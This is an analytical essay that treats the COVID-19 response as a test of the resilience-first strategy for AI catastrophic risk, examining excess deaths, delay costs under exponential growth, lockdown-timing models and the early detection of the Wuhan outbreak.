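# The COVID-19 response as a test of societal resilience to novel, fast-moving threats

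## The resilience strategy and the pandemic that tests it

Societal resilience is a society's capacity to limit harm from a shock, keep functioning, recover and adapt. Some researchers argue that governments should make resilience their main defence against catastrophic risks from artificial intelligence (AI), ahead of restrictions on who may have powerful AI systems. The case for this strategy depends partly on whether a society can rely on adapting to a catastrophic threat that is new and spreads within weeks. COVID-19, a respiratory disease that appeared in China in late 2019, confronted almost every government in the world with such a threat at the same time. By 2020, writers on AI risk were debating how good a rehearsal it was for an AI catastrophe.

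The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found little concrete research on whether resilience measures work against AI harms, and it took its examples from older risks. It lists contact tracing, quarantine, early detection networks, and stockpiles of vaccines and antibiotics as measures against an AI-enabled biological attack. Governments used or tried to use nearly all of these tools against COVID-19.

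### Resilience, prevention and nonproliferation

Prevention means stopping a threat from arising or from reaching a population. Nonproliferation is a form of prevention that limits how many actors can obtain a dangerous capability. For AI, that could mean export controls on chips, licences for developers, or a ban on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Adaptation means changing defences and behaviour so that a threat that already exists does less harm.

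*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes restriction from adaptation by where each intervenes in a causal chain. Someone develops an AI capability, it spreads to users, a user does something dangerous with it, the act causes an initial harm, and that harm leads to wider damage. Restrictions act on development and spread, while adaptation takes both as given and acts on the later steps. For example, if a criminal uses AI to write fraudulent emails to an arms manufacturer's staff, the company can adapt by making employees' contact details harder to find, training them to recognise such emails, or keeping false documents on its servers so that stolen files mislead whoever buys them.

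The best-known statement of the resilience-first strategy is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform economies over decades, as electricity did, and they recommend resilience as the overall approach to its catastrophic risks. They take their definition from the legal scholars Marchant and Stevens, whose *Resilience* (2017) defines it in its simplest form as "the capacity of a system to deal with harm". On this view, a resilient system may change a good deal under stress, as long as it keeps its core values and functions. Marchant and Stevens give resilience two dimensions. In their example of a storm that hits an electricity network, these are how few households lose power and how fast the company restores it.

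Narayanan and Kapoor stretch the idea a little. They also count shocks that have not yet hurt anyone, such as the theft of a model or a sudden jump in what attackers can do, and they want resilience to make harm less likely after such a shock as well as less severe. They sort the measures into four groups:

- general protection for the foundations of democracy, including the free press and equitable labour markets;
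- the groundwork for good defences and good policy, such as research funding, technical expertise in government, transparency rules for AI developers and international cooperation;
- measures aimed at AI risks directly, such as early warning systems, defences against risks that researchers have already identified, mandatory reporting of adverse events, and incentives for defenders to adopt AI;
- steps that spread power out, such as promoting competition, releasing models openly and dividing oversight among several regulators.

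They think everything except the last group is worth doing whatever AI turns out to be. They concede that spreading power out could make a superintelligent AI harder to control, but they still cautiously recommend it and want policymakers to be ready to change course.

They argue that nonproliferation would be hard to enforce. The knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, training is getting cheaper, and malicious actors can ignore licensing rules, so enforcement would require unprecedented international coordination and harsher measures every year. They also think nonproliferation makes a society brittle. If most applications run on a few approved models, a single flaw exposes them all, much as worms exploited the dominance of Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. And a government that relies on keeping a capability secret may be unprepared if it leaks.

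At least in its milder forms, this position is no longer fringe. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes resilience as a necessary part of long-term risk management, "particularly when prevention is difficult". In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) favour a broad range of defences in which resilience, currently the most neglected, "must become central".

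### Why slow adoption is no protection against attackers

In a 2026 reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, also for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan write that their view of misuse rests on the balance between attack and defence, not on slow adoption, which supports their forecast about jobs. Firms may take decades to absorb AI, but that doesn't give society decades to prepare for misuse, because attackers face fewer delays. A hospital that wants to use a new AI system has to buy it, test it, retrain its staff and satisfy regulators, while someone who wants to attack the hospital can skip those steps.

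The question is then who gains more from a given capability, and how quickly defenders can use it. Kapoor and Narayanan draw mostly on cybersecurity to answer this. Automated tools for finding software flaws have outperformed unaided humans for years, and anyone could download them. Defenders had the same tools as attackers and better access to their own systems, so the tools ended up strengthening defence. They admit that attackers had the advantage for a time when worms first spread across the internet, and that 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines.

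That admission matters more for a threat that is lethal and spreads on its own, because most of the harm may come before defenders catch up. A company can restore a website, and economies could absorb the billions of dollars that worms cost. Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that the best AI models are at most a few months ahead of widely available ones. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls this sort of interval an adaptation buffer. A pandemic is a better test than computer worms of what a society can do in a few months.

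Marchant and Stevens propose resilience for only some dangers. They match four tools of governance to typical cases: risk analysis for a new chemical, liability for a crash involving an autonomous car, resilience for AI, and precaution for research that makes influenza viruses more contagious or more deadly. They reason that a modified virus could cause catastrophic and irreversible damage if it escaped, so scientists should do such research only under the strictest safeguards, "if at all". They put AI under resilience because its catastrophic risks looked "diffuse and distant" in 2017. Their reasoning could therefore support precaution for an AI system able to help someone build such a virus. They add that less precaution may be necessary where resilience is strong, but how strong it is against a new virus is an empirical question.

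To counter bioweapons, Narayanan and Kapoor propose controlling dangerous materials and equipment and screening orders for synthetic DNA, rather than restricting the AI model. These are good proposals, but by the definitions above they are prevention, because they try to stop the outbreak from starting. The resilience-first strategy therefore includes some prevention, and COVID-19 tests the rest, which has to work after the screening has failed.

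### What the strategy asks of a society

Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a cycle of identifying and assessing a risk, identifying and assessing possible responses, putting the chosen ones into practice and measuring the result. They use "resilience" to mean the capacity to keep that cycle going. Several things can stall it, they say, including a lack of shared understanding, weak institutions and poor international coordination. Kapoor and Narayanan say that resilience requires governments to legislate, find money, work across agencies, build early warning systems and get information out fast, and that the US federal government is not well known for its competence at these tasks. They think this helps explain why officials find restrictions on a few AI companies so attractive, because the executive can impose them alone.

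Meeting these demands when a threat develops within weeks requires a few capacities. Somebody has to notice the threat while it is still small. Officials have to agree to act, usually on poor evidence and across agencies and borders. Researchers and manufacturers have to produce a countermeasure (a test, a vaccine, a drug, a software patch) and update it if the threat changes. Others have to deploy it to the people who need it. The public has to believe those who ask for its cooperation, and officials need legal authority for what they order.

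Detection, decision, production, deployment and updating happen in sequence, so their delays add up. Even an excellent vaccine saves nobody from a wave of infection that has already passed. Trust and legal authority affect every step, since people who distrust a health agency may refuse its tests as well as its vaccines. Strength in one capacity can partly make up for weakness in another. For example, a country that notices an outbreak early and closes its border can wait longer for a vaccine. Averages over the whole response hide these relationships, so each capacity needs its own assessment.

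### The pandemic in outline

On 31 December 2019, health officials in the central Chinese city of Wuhan reported a cluster of pneumonia cases of unknown cause. Chinese scientists published the new virus's genome in the second week of January 2020, and the government locked Wuhan down on 23 January. The World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations health agency, declared an international emergency on 30 January. On 11 March it called the outbreak a pandemic and deplored both its spread and the "alarming levels of inaction". By the end of March, governments across Europe and much of the United States had ordered people to stay at home.

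The United Kingdom gave its first vaccine doses outside trials on 8 December 2020. During 2021, Delta, a more contagious variant, displaced earlier ones across most of the world. That November, scientists in southern Africa reported another variant, Omicron. The WHO declared the emergency over on 5 May 2023.

Official counts of COVID-19 deaths understate the toll. *The WHO estimates of excess mortality associated with the COVID-19 pandemic* (Msemburi, Karlinsky and colleagues, 2022) cites uneven access to tests and inconsistent certification of causes of death. Researchers therefore estimate excess deaths, the deaths from all causes above the number expected without the pandemic. This measure also includes people who died because hospitals were full or had postponed their care. Many countries lack complete death records, so part of any global total comes from a statistical model.

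The WHO estimated 14.91 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, 9.49 million more than the official count, according to *Force majeure impact on citizen science*. In a separate analysis, *Global age-sex-specific mortality, life expectancy, and population estimates in 204 countries*, the Global Burden of Disease project estimated 5.89 million for 2020 and 9.97 million for 2021, or nearly 15.9 million in total. For 2020 to 2023, WHO's *World health statistics 2026* (2026) gives 22.1 million excess deaths, compared with 7.0 million reported deaths. Excess deaths peaked at 10.4 million in 2021 and were still at 3.3 million in 2023.

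Recovery, the other dimension in Marchant and Stevens' storm example, looks much better. Global life expectancy fell from 73.4 years in 2019 to a low of 71.5 in 2021 (The New Indian Express, *Global life expectancy nearly back to pre-Covid levels, but healthy years lag*, 2026). By 2023 it had climbed back to 73.3, although healthy life expectancy was still 0.4 years below its earlier level (Global Issues, *Global life expectancy bounces back to near pre-pandemic levels, WHO says*, 2026). Life expectancy can overstate recovery because it is based on the death rates of a given year, so it can return to normal regardless of how many people died in earlier years.

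### Two baselines for judging the response

Some 16 million deaths in two years could count as a success or a failure, depending on the baseline. One possible baseline is the record of the best-performing countries. *Global age-sex-specific mortality, life expectancy, and population estimates in 204 countries* lists seven countries and territories where fewer people died in 2020 and 2021 combined than expected from past trends: Taiwan, Mongolia, Japan, New Zealand, Iceland, Antigua and Barbuda, and Barbados. By that standard, almost all of the world's excess deaths were avoidable. But every place on the list except Mongolia is an island or a group of islands, and it is hard to say how closely a country with long, busy land borders could have matched their record. Their success was also hard to sustain. Twenty countries and territories had fewer deaths than expected in 2020, but only New Zealand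 and Barbados did in 2021.

The alternative is to ask what would have happened with no response at all. Nobody observed that world, so any figure for it comes from a model, and a simple one is enough to show the logic. Let R be the average number of people whom one infected person infects at the start of an outbreak. In the standard textbook model, the share *z* of the population that eventually catches the disease satisfies

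*z* = 1 − e^(−R*z*)

With R at 2.5, *z* is about 0.89, or roughly 6.9 billion infections in a world of 7.8 billion people. If the disease killed 0.5% of those infected, about 35 million people would die; at 0.3%, about 21 million would. The values are illustrative and the model is crude. Leaving out people who would have stayed at home without an order makes the estimates too high, while leaving out overwhelmed hospitals and reinfection by new variants makes them too low.

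Nearly 16 million people died. If 35 million would have died without the response, it averted more than half of those deaths; if 21 million would have died, it averted about a quarter. The response looks like a failure compared with New Zealand or Japan, where deaths over the two years stayed below the expected number. If every country had done as well, nearly all of those 16 million people would have lived.

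How well countries did also depends on the baseline. High-income countries as a group had about 90 excess deaths per 100,000 people a year in 2020 and 2021, far worse than Japan, whose rate was below zero. But their two-year total of about 180 per 100,000 is well below the roughly 445 that the illustrative model with a fatality rate of 0.5% gives for the world as a whole, and the model would give more for countries with so many old people. Bulgaria did poorly against both baselines. Its rate of 521 a year, the highest anywhere, amounts to about one excess death for every hundred inhabitants over the two years.

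The choice of baseline matters for the resilience-first strategy. A comparison with no response shows whether adaptation was worthwhile, and on these numbers it clearly was. The claim that a society can *rely* on adaptation is stronger, because it also depends on how many people die while the society adapts. If COVID-19 had been ten times as lethal and the response had averted the same share of deaths, the toll for 2020 and 2021 would have been close to 160 million.

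## What a delay costs when a threat grows exponentially

The number of people who die while a society adapts depends on how long it takes to adapt and how fast the threat grows in the meantime. A new infectious disease grows exponentially at first, because each case can cause several more and almost nobody is immune. If *N*₀ people have the infection on day 0 and the number grows at a rate *r* per day, then after *t* days it is

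*N*(*t*) = *N*₀e^(*rt*)

If infections grow exponentially at a rate *r* per day, they double every *T* = ln 2/*r* days, or about 0.69/*r*. A delay of *d* days before anything slows the growth multiplies the number of infections by 2^(*d*/*T*). With a doubling time of three days, a week's delay means about 5 times as many infections and two weeks' delay about 25 times as many.

Small errors in the estimated doubling time cause large errors in the predicted effect of a delay. Until 20 March 2020, the British government's scientific advisers assumed that cases doubled every five to six days, in line with early estimates from China. *Challenges in control of COVID-19* (Pellis, Scarabel et al., 2021) found that confirmed cases in European countries had doubled about every three days before restrictions began, with a range of 2.2 to 4.3. Hospital and intensive care admissions in Italy grew at least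 as fast, so increased testing can't explain the result. In a statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), the epidemiologist Neil Ferguson estimated the British doubling time in mid-March at 3.7 to 4.2 days. A two-week delay would multiply infections by five to seven on the advisers' original assumption, and by 10 to 14 on Ferguson's estimate.

Public discussion focused instead on R, the average number of people each case infects. An outbreak shrinks when R is below 1, so a country where R is 4 has to prevent more than three in four infections. But R doesn't measure how fast an outbreak grows. *Inferring change points in the spread of COVID-19*, a study of Germany, estimated that each infected person initially infected 0.41 others a day and that infected people recovered at a rate of 0.12 a day. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an R of about 3.4. Subtracting the second from the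 first gives a growth rate of 0.29 a day, which means cases doubled every 2.4 days. If both rates were half as large, R would be the same, but cases would double every 4.8 days.

Acting late also means restricting people for longer, because outbreaks usually shrink more slowly than they grow. In *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths*, Arnold, Gilthorpe and colleagues (2022) estimated that daily confirmed cases in England multiplied by about 1.21 each day at first, by 1.06 under voluntary distancing and by 0.96 under lockdown. At the initial rate, cases multiply by 3.8 in a week, and lockdown takes about 33 days to undo that. In their simulation, starting both the voluntary measures and the lockdown a week earlier cuts the time in full lockdown from 69 days to 35. Alternatively, a harsher lockdown that reduced cases by 8% a day would undo the extra week of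 growth in 16 days.

### The response chain as a sum of delays

As a formula, the total delay between the first harm and protection is

*D* = *d*(detect) + *d*(decide) + *d*(produce) + *d*(deploy)

Each time the threat changes, updating the countermeasure adds another delay. While growth remains exponential, cutting a day from any step reduces total growth by the same factor, but no step can be cut by more than its own length. Suppose officials need 10 days to notice an outbreak and 7 to agree on distancing rules, which take 3 days to come into force. If infections double every three days, they grow about 100-fold over those 20 days. Halving the time the rules take to come into force reduces this to about 72-fold, while halving the time to detection reduces it to 32-fold.

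Officials also have to wait to learn whether a measure is working. People with COVID-19 took about five days to develop symptoms, and in the UK those who needed hospital care took about another five to get there. Pellis and colleagues conclude that where most confirmed cases are hospital patients, at least nine days pass before a new measure shows in the figures, long enough for cases to rise eightfold. After the UK asked people with symptoms to isolate from 13 March, confirmed cases kept growing at the old rate for about nine days. A government that waits for the result of one measure before adding another may see cases double three times during each wait. Doubling hospital capacity would make up for only three days of delay. In a simulation in *Effective pandemic policy design through feedback does not need accurate predictions*, cutting the measurement delay from 14 days to 2 reduced total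 cases by 80% and slightly reduced the restrictions needed.

Early warning is valuable mainly for measures that can begin at once, such as distancing or closing a border. It makes less difference to a vaccine. If production takes 300 days and deployment 100, noticing the outbreak ten days sooner shortens the total time by about 2%. An unchecked first wave would be over long before then, since a virus that starts with 100 infections and doubles every three days would run out of people to infect in a country of 67 million after 58 days. Measures that begin at once can also allow more time for producing and deploying a vaccine. If they stretch the doubling time from 3 days to 12, the same growth takes 232 days, and if they push R below 1, it doesn't happen.

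### Estimates of an earlier lockdown

To estimate how many deaths an earlier response would have prevented in the United States, Sen Pei, Sasikiran Kandula and Jeffrey Shaman built a model of transmission within and between 3,142 counties. They fitted it to data on reported infections, deaths and people's movements, then reran the spring of 2020 as if the changes in transmission seen from 15 March onwards had begun one or two weeks earlier. According to the final figures, in Columbia University Mailman School of Public Health's *COVID-19 Projections*, starting a week earlier would have prevented 32,335 deaths, or 49% of those reported by 3 May, and starting two weeks earlier would have prevented 59,351, or 91%. In the New York area, starting a week earlier would have prevented 78% of reported deaths.

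The best-known British estimate, given in the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary*, is that locking down a week earlier would have reduced deaths in England by approximately 23,000 by 1 July 2020. The number comes from *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic* (Knock, Whittles and colleagues, 2021), which modelled the virus in care homes, hospitals and the wider community in seven English regions, using data on deaths, tests, hospital patients, social contacts and antibodies. Moving the lockdown a week earlier reduced first-wave deaths in the model from 48,600 to 25,600 (95% credible interval 15,900 to 38,400), and moving it a week later raised them to 132,800. Extending the lockdown by two weeks had a smaller effect, preventing about 8,300 deaths by early December.

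The Inquiry's executive summary claimed that modelling "has established" this reduction. The UK's Office for Statistics Regulation called that claim overconfident in a February 2026 letter, *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*. It had also confirmed with Ferguson that the model moved both the voluntary measures of 16 March and the compulsory lockdown a week earlier, so the 23,000 figure can't measure the effect of an earlier legal order alone. The Inquiry's secretary, Ben Connah, accepted in *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson* that the wording was too definitive but stood by the finding that the lockdown came a week late.

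In a local model reported by Washington University School of Medicine, a two-week delay in St. Louis's public health orders would have raised deaths by mid-June from 482 to 3,292. The last column of the table gives the doubling time that would produce each estimated effect in the simple formula.

| Place and change in timing | Model | Estimated effect | Equivalent doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
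| United States, 1 week earlier | Pei, Kandula and Shaman | 49% fewer deaths | 7.2 days |
| United States, 2 weeks earlier | Pei, Kandula and Shaman | 91% fewer deaths | 4.0 days |
| New York area, 1 week earlier | Pei, Kandula and Shaman | 78% fewer deaths | 3.2 days |
| England, 1 week earlier | Knock and colleagues | 47% fewer deaths | 7.6 days |
| England, 1 week later | Knock and colleagues | 2.7 times as many deaths | 4.8 days |
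| England, 1 week earlier | Arnold and colleagues | 74% fewer cases | 3.6 days |
| St. Louis, 2 weeks later | Washington University School of Medicine | 6.8 times as many deaths | 5.1 days |

All of these are longer than three days, so the models imply a smaller effect than the formula gives for a three-day doubling time. For the same one-week shift in England, Arnold and colleagues estimate 34,000 fewer deaths by 1 June, one and a half times the Inquiry's figure. Their method is close to the formula, which gives almost exactly their 74% reduction when cases grow by a factor of 1.21 a day for a week. Their result therefore doesn't independently confirm the formula.

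### Voluntary caution and the effect of orders

Many Americans stopped going out before anyone ordered them to. Goolsbee and Syverson (2020, *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion*) used mobile phone records to track visits to 2.25 million businesses. They compared businesses in the same commuting zone but under different rules, such as those in Moline, Illinois, which had a stay-at-home order, and neighbouring Davenport, Iowa, which had none. Visits fell by 60 percentage points overall, and legal restrictions explained only 7 of them. In a comparison that ignored location, the orders would have seemed to cause most of the decline, because severe outbreaks both frightened customers and prompted officials to act. Visits fell further where more local people had died, and busy shops lost a larger share of their customers than quiet ones.

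This weakens the American estimate, because Pei, Kandula and Shaman moved the whole change in behaviour to an earlier date, when people had seen fewer deaths and had less reason to stay at home. They acknowledge that the public might have been slower to comply. However, visits to shops are an imperfect guide to infection, since people also catch the virus in offices, schools and homes. Orders also still have a purpose when people are cautious voluntarily. In comments published by Chicago Booth, Syverson points out that people take care only until the inconvenience outweighs their own risk, without accounting for the harm of infecting others.

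Researchers dispute whether infections in England were already falling when the lockdown began on 24 March. Wood, Wit and colleagues (2024), in *Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response*, concluded that they were, based on the dates of hospital deaths and the usual time between infection and death. A survey that asked people with antibodies when their symptoms had started supports this. Wood and colleagues also applied their method to nine other countries, and found that infections began to fall at the time of a lockdown only in Belgium's first lockdown and Italy's second. They accept that lockdowns probably made waves subside faster.

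They also criticise the model behind the 23,000 figure. It let the trend in contact rates change only at 12 selected points tied to government action, so it could not easily capture changes in behaviour at other times. Two of them rebuilt the model with a more flexible curve and revised some of its other assumptions, and in their version infections peaked before the lockdown. This casts particular doubt on the estimate of 132,800 deaths for a lockdown a week later, because infections might have kept falling without one. An earlier Imperial College model had predicted about 35,000 first-wave deaths for Sweden under distancing short of a full lockdown, but Sweden had fewer than 6,000.

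The evidence from deaths and antibodies makes Wood and colleagues' account of the timing more convincing than a model that largely assumed the timing. But this evidence is much more useful for working out what stopped the growth than for estimating the harm done by a week of it. Far fewer people would have been infected if whatever reversed the English outbreak, whether advice, fear or law, had worked a week sooner. The Inquiry thinks earlier advisory measures might have made the lockdown shorter or unnecessary.

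### Immunity and postponed deaths

Exponential growth also slows as people recover and become immune. It slows sooner than simple models suggest, because the most sociable and most susceptible people tend to catch the virus first. Wood and colleagues describe this with a coefficient λ, which is 1 if everyone is alike and rises with the differences between people. The share *x* of the population that eventually catches the disease then satisfies

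*x* = 1 − (1 + (λ − 1)R*x*)^(−1/(λ − 1))

As λ approaches 1, this becomes the textbook formula that gave a final share of 89% for an R of 2.5. Wood and colleagues cite an estimate of 2.9 for λ in England and Scotland, which lowers the share to about 45%. That would reduce the illustrative toll of 35 million deaths in a world with no response to about 18 million for a single wave, though fading immunity and new variants would have brought more waves.

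Immunity had less effect on the early growth than on what followed, because few people had any at first. Knock and colleagues estimate that even by December 2020 the share of people ever infected ranged from 7.6% in South West England to 22.3% in London. But during England's November lockdown R was about 0.88, and they estimate that it would have been 1.05 without the immunity from the first wave. If an earlier lockdown in March had prevented most of that immunity, the November restrictions might have failed to shrink the outbreak. They warn that an earlier first lockdown could have led to a larger second wave unless the autumn measures also came sooner.

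Some of the 23,000 deaths would therefore have happened in the winter instead. But postponing an infection still made it less likely to be fatal. Over the first wave in England, the share of infected people who died fell from an estimated 1.00% to 0.79%, probably because treatment improved and hospitals were under less strain, and vaccination began in December. Starting a week earlier, with the public responding as it later did, could plausibly have halved first-wave deaths in England. The reduction over the whole pandemic would have been smaller, and how much smaller depends on what the government did that autumn.

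Restrictions are expensive, and officials who wait may learn that they don't need them. Wood and colleagues estimate that the UK's measures cost more than ten times the £30,000 per year of life saved that its health authorities usually accept for a new treatment. But once an outbreak is large enough to force a lockdown anyway, waiting raises the cost per year of life saved, because the lockdown lasts longer and saves fewer people. *Optimal timing of one-shot interventions for epidemic control* says that an outbreak that doubles every three days leaves "effectively no time to learn about the disease" before officials have to decide.

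## How the outbreak was detected, and how late

The first infection in Wuhan probably occurred four to six weeks before 27 December 2019, when a disease control agency first received a report of something unusual. Chinese authorities took another three and a half weeks to confirm that the virus spread from person to person. The first delay was mostly biological, since there were too few patients at first to notice, but much of the second was political.

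### The first infections and the first patients

Nobody recorded the first infection, so researchers infer its date from the virus's genome, which gained about two mutations a month. The number of differences between early samples shows roughly how long ago they shared an ancestor. The outbreak may be older than that ancestor, because early chains of infection can die out before anyone takes a sample. *Timing the SARS-CoV-2 index case in Hubei province* (Pekar, Worobey and colleagues, 2021) therefore combined this molecular clock with simulated outbreaks, and dated the first infection to between mid-October and mid-November 2019. *The molecular epidemiology of multiple zoonotic origins of SARS-CoV-2* (Pekar, Magee and colleagues, 2022) corrected the date of the first known case and excluded sequencing errors, which moved the estimate to around 18 November, with a range from 23 October to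 8 December. *Using early detection data to estimate the date of emergence* (Jijón, Czuppon and colleagues, 2024) used the dates on which 3,072 patients fell ill instead of genomes, and estimated 28 November.

In the 2021 simulations, about four people had the virus on 17 November and nine on 1 December, and hospital admissions didn't rise until mid- to late December. If the later dates are right, the true numbers were probably lower. No realistic system would have found nine people in a city of 11 million. About 70% of the simulated outbreaks died out on their own, typically after a single infection, so a system sensitive enough to catch the virus in November would have raised many alarms about outbreaks that were about to end.

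Chinese authorities originally gave 8 December as the date the first known patient, an accountant, fell ill. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fresh look at earliest COVID cases points to live-animal market* (2021), his fever that day came from an infection after dental surgery, and his COVID-19 symptoms began eight days later. The earliest clear case is now a seafood vendor at Wuhan's Huanan market, who fell ill on 10 December and entered hospital on the 16th. Detection was then difficult because pneumonia is common in winter and has many causes, and doctors had no test for a virus that nobody had described.

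### From a doctor's report to a public warning

Zhang Jixian, who ran respiratory medicine at a Wuhan hospital, saw unusual hazy patches in the lung scans of a married couple. The Los Angeles Times' *A timeline of COVID-19's first weeks in Wuhan* (2021) recounts that she insisted on scanning their son too, although he had no symptoms of pneumonia, and found the same patches. She reasoned that three members of a family were unlikely to fall ill together unless the disease was infectious. Her hospital told the district's disease control centre on 27 December, according to the Congressional Research Service's chronology, *COVID-19 and China*.

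On the same day, a genomics company phoned another Wuhan hospital to say that a sample taken on 24 December contained a new coronavirus. The company had already sequenced most of the genome, according to Caixin Global's *How Early Signs of a SARS-Like Virus Were Spotted, Spread, and Throttled* (2020), and its executives went to Wuhan to discuss the result with hospital and disease control officials. A second company, BGI Genomics, finished sequencing a sample by 29 December, but a source there later said the company hadn't understood what it had found because it hadn't known that several people had the same illness. The first company took only three days to identify the virus, but it was harder to connect an unusual genome in a laboratory with a cluster of unusual cases in a hospital.

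Wuhan's health commission sent two urgent notices to hospitals on 30 December, and people leaked each one online within about 12 minutes. That afternoon Ai Fen, head of emergency medicine at Wuhan Central Hospital, read a laboratory report that wrongly said a patient had SARS, a related disease that killed 774 people in 2002 and 2003. She circled the result in red and sent the report to colleagues, and Li Wenliang, an eye doctor at the same hospital, passed it on to former classmates. The mistaken match to a familiar disease alarmed far more people than the correct identification had three days earlier.

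Chinese journalists confirmed the notices the next morning. A user of ProMED, an open mailing list for outbreak news, posted a machine translation of one of their articles, and staff at WHO headquarters learned of the outbreak from that post. Wuhan's health commission then announced 27 cases. The four-day delay between Zhang's report and this announcement was mainly political, since officials had meant the notices for hospitals only.

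Automated news monitoring would have found little evidence of the outbreak before the leak. Kpozehouen, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Using Open-Source Intelligence to Detect Early Signals of COVID-19 in China*, found 11 Chinese reports of pneumonia from October to December 2019, compared with 12 in the same months of 2018. A report of a suspected new coronavirus had appeared on 26 December, but its link no longer worked. The researchers suspect censorship, though the small number of patients would also explain most of the lack of coverage.

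### The genome and human-to-human spread

Other countries needed the genome to build tests and vaccines, and they got it on 11 January, when a team led by Zhang Yongzhen of Fudan University posted it online. At least three other Chinese teams had sequenced the virus by 3 January. According to the US House Energy and Commerce Committee's *E&C Investigation Reveals China’s Lack of COVID-19 Transparency*, the virologist Lili Ren had submitted a nearly complete sequence to GenBank, a public American database, on 28 December. Firstpost's *Chinese scientist revealed COVID sequence weeks ahead of official release* explains that GenBank's reviewers asked her for missing annotations three days later and removed the submission from the queue when she didn't supply them. That part of the delay was clerical, but Chinese officials were also withholding information at the time.

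Human-to-human transmission was confirmed on 20 January, 24 days after Zhang Jixian had inferred it from one family. Doctors initially had some reason to doubt it, because many patients had a link to the Huanan market and could have caught the virus from animals there. Laboratory tests for the virus also did not reach Wuhan until 11 January, according to the review *Covid-19*. But evidence was growing that animals were not the only source. Between 10 and 15 January, doctors in Shenzhen, 550 miles away, identified a cluster in a family that had visited Wuhan, according to *Lessons learned 1 year after SARS-CoV-2 emergence leading to COVID-19 pandemic*. Medical staff in Wuhan were also falling ill, while the city's health commission reported no new cases between 3 and 16 January.

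In the 2021 simulations, which matched the early trend in Wuhan, infections doubled about every 4.1 days, growing roughly 60-fold over 24 days. Jijón and colleagues estimate that about 63,000 people had been infected by mid-January, and that about 5% of infections ever appeared in the case records.

### A reporting system that doctors didn't use

China already had a system for detecting diseases like COVID-19. The government set it up in 2004, after SARS, and asked every hospital to report pneumonia of unknown cause. A case met the definition if the patient had a fever above 38°C, signs of pneumonia on a scan, a normal or low white blood cell count, and no improvement after three to five days of antibiotics. Xiang, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Lessons from an active surveillance pilot*, checked how well the system worked by reading patients' records in two hospitals for three months in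 2016. They found 335 patients who met the definition. Doctors had reported none of them to the national system, and in 76% of interviews they said they hadn't known it existed. One case did reach the local disease control centre, which tested for influenza and found none, but nobody then entered the patient in the system, even though the cause was still unknown.

Laboratories in the national pneumonia surveillance system tested for only a few known viruses. According to *Use of National Pneumonia Surveillance to Describe Influenza A(H7N9) Virus Epidemiology*, before 2013 reports rose above a minimum only during known outbreaks of SARS and H5N1 bird flu, the only two diseases tested for. The system missed the early COVID-19 patients in Wuhan in December 2019, according to an analysis by the evolutionary biologist Michael Worobey that was covered by Scrip, a pharmaceutical news service.

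Making doctors report everything wouldn't have solved the problem. When officials simplified the reporting procedure in 2013, doctors reported 1,118 cases in five weeks, more than in the previous ten years, and laboratories couldn't keep up. Xiang and colleagues estimate that full reporting would produce hundreds of thousands of cases a year. Somebody has to pick out the few that matter, and a new disease has no test to identify them. A system built to find known threats therefore finds a new one when an alert person notices something odd.

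That is also how doctors caught H7N9, another new bird flu, in Shanghai in 2013. An emergency doctor noticed that a pneumonia patient was closely related to an earlier one and raised the alarm at 1:10 in the morning. By 2:30 the hospital had phoned the local disease control centre. *Early Surveillance and Public Health Emergency Responses* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) counts this as day 6 after the first patient entered hospital, compared with day 20 for COVID-19, but it starts the COVID-19 count on 8 December, the accountant's mistaken date. Counting from the seafood vendor's admission on 16 December, Zhang Jixian's hospital reported on day 12, so Shanghai was faster by about six days rather than 14. Identifying the virus took 31 days in 2013 and only 12 in the COVID-19 outbreak. Laboratories had improved a great deal in six years, but the first alarm still depended on a doctor noticing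 that patients were related.

### What routine monitoring would have gained

Testing for new pathogens all the time depends less on luck. Liu, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Quantitatively assessing early detection strategies for mitigating COVID-19 and future pandemics*, simulated outbreaks in which each infected person has some chance of showing up in a monitoring system, and counted the infections before the system would raise an alarm. They checked the model against the first detections in the 50 US states, where it was off by just under a week on average. They estimate that the outbreak in Wuhan had reached 3,413 cases when doctors and officials recognised it. If hospitals had routinely tested emergency patients with severe infections for coronaviruses and other high-risk families, the alarm would have come at 2,292 cases, three days earlier. Wastewater monitoring would have raised the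 alarm at 4,575 cases, later than the outbreak was actually recognised, and testing sick air passengers wouldn't have helped either.

A simple formula explains most of the results. The expected number of cases at detection is approximately

*C* = *d*R₀^*g*/*p*

where *d* is the number of detected cases that triggers an alarm, *p* is the share of infected people whom the system tests, R₀ is the initial value of R, and *g* is the delay from infection to result, measured in generations of infection. Hospital monitoring does badly on two counts with COVID-19. Only a small share of infected people ever need a hospital, and those who do arrive a week or more after infection. Speed matters more than coverage here. With an R₀ of 2.5, cutting the delay by one generation reduces *C* by 60%, while testing twice as many people reduces it by 50%.

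Wastewater monitoring has a shorter delay than hospital monitoring, because people shed the virus before they are ill enough to go to hospital. But a laboratory can test only a tiny sample of the sewage, so a certain share of the population has to be infected before the virus shows up, and in a large city that means many people. The treatment plants in the Wuhan model serve about 650,000 people each. In areas of fewer than 480,000 people, wastewater monitoring would have detected the outbreak before it was actually discovered, and the median plant worldwide serves only 30,000. Wastewater monitoring also works well for diseases such as polio, which spread widely while putting few people in hospital. The largest gain in the study is for HIV, which hospital monitoring could have detected 110 weeks sooner. Routine monitoring therefore gains the most time against diseases that spread slowly and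 with few obvious symptoms, and the least against one that spreads like COVID-19.

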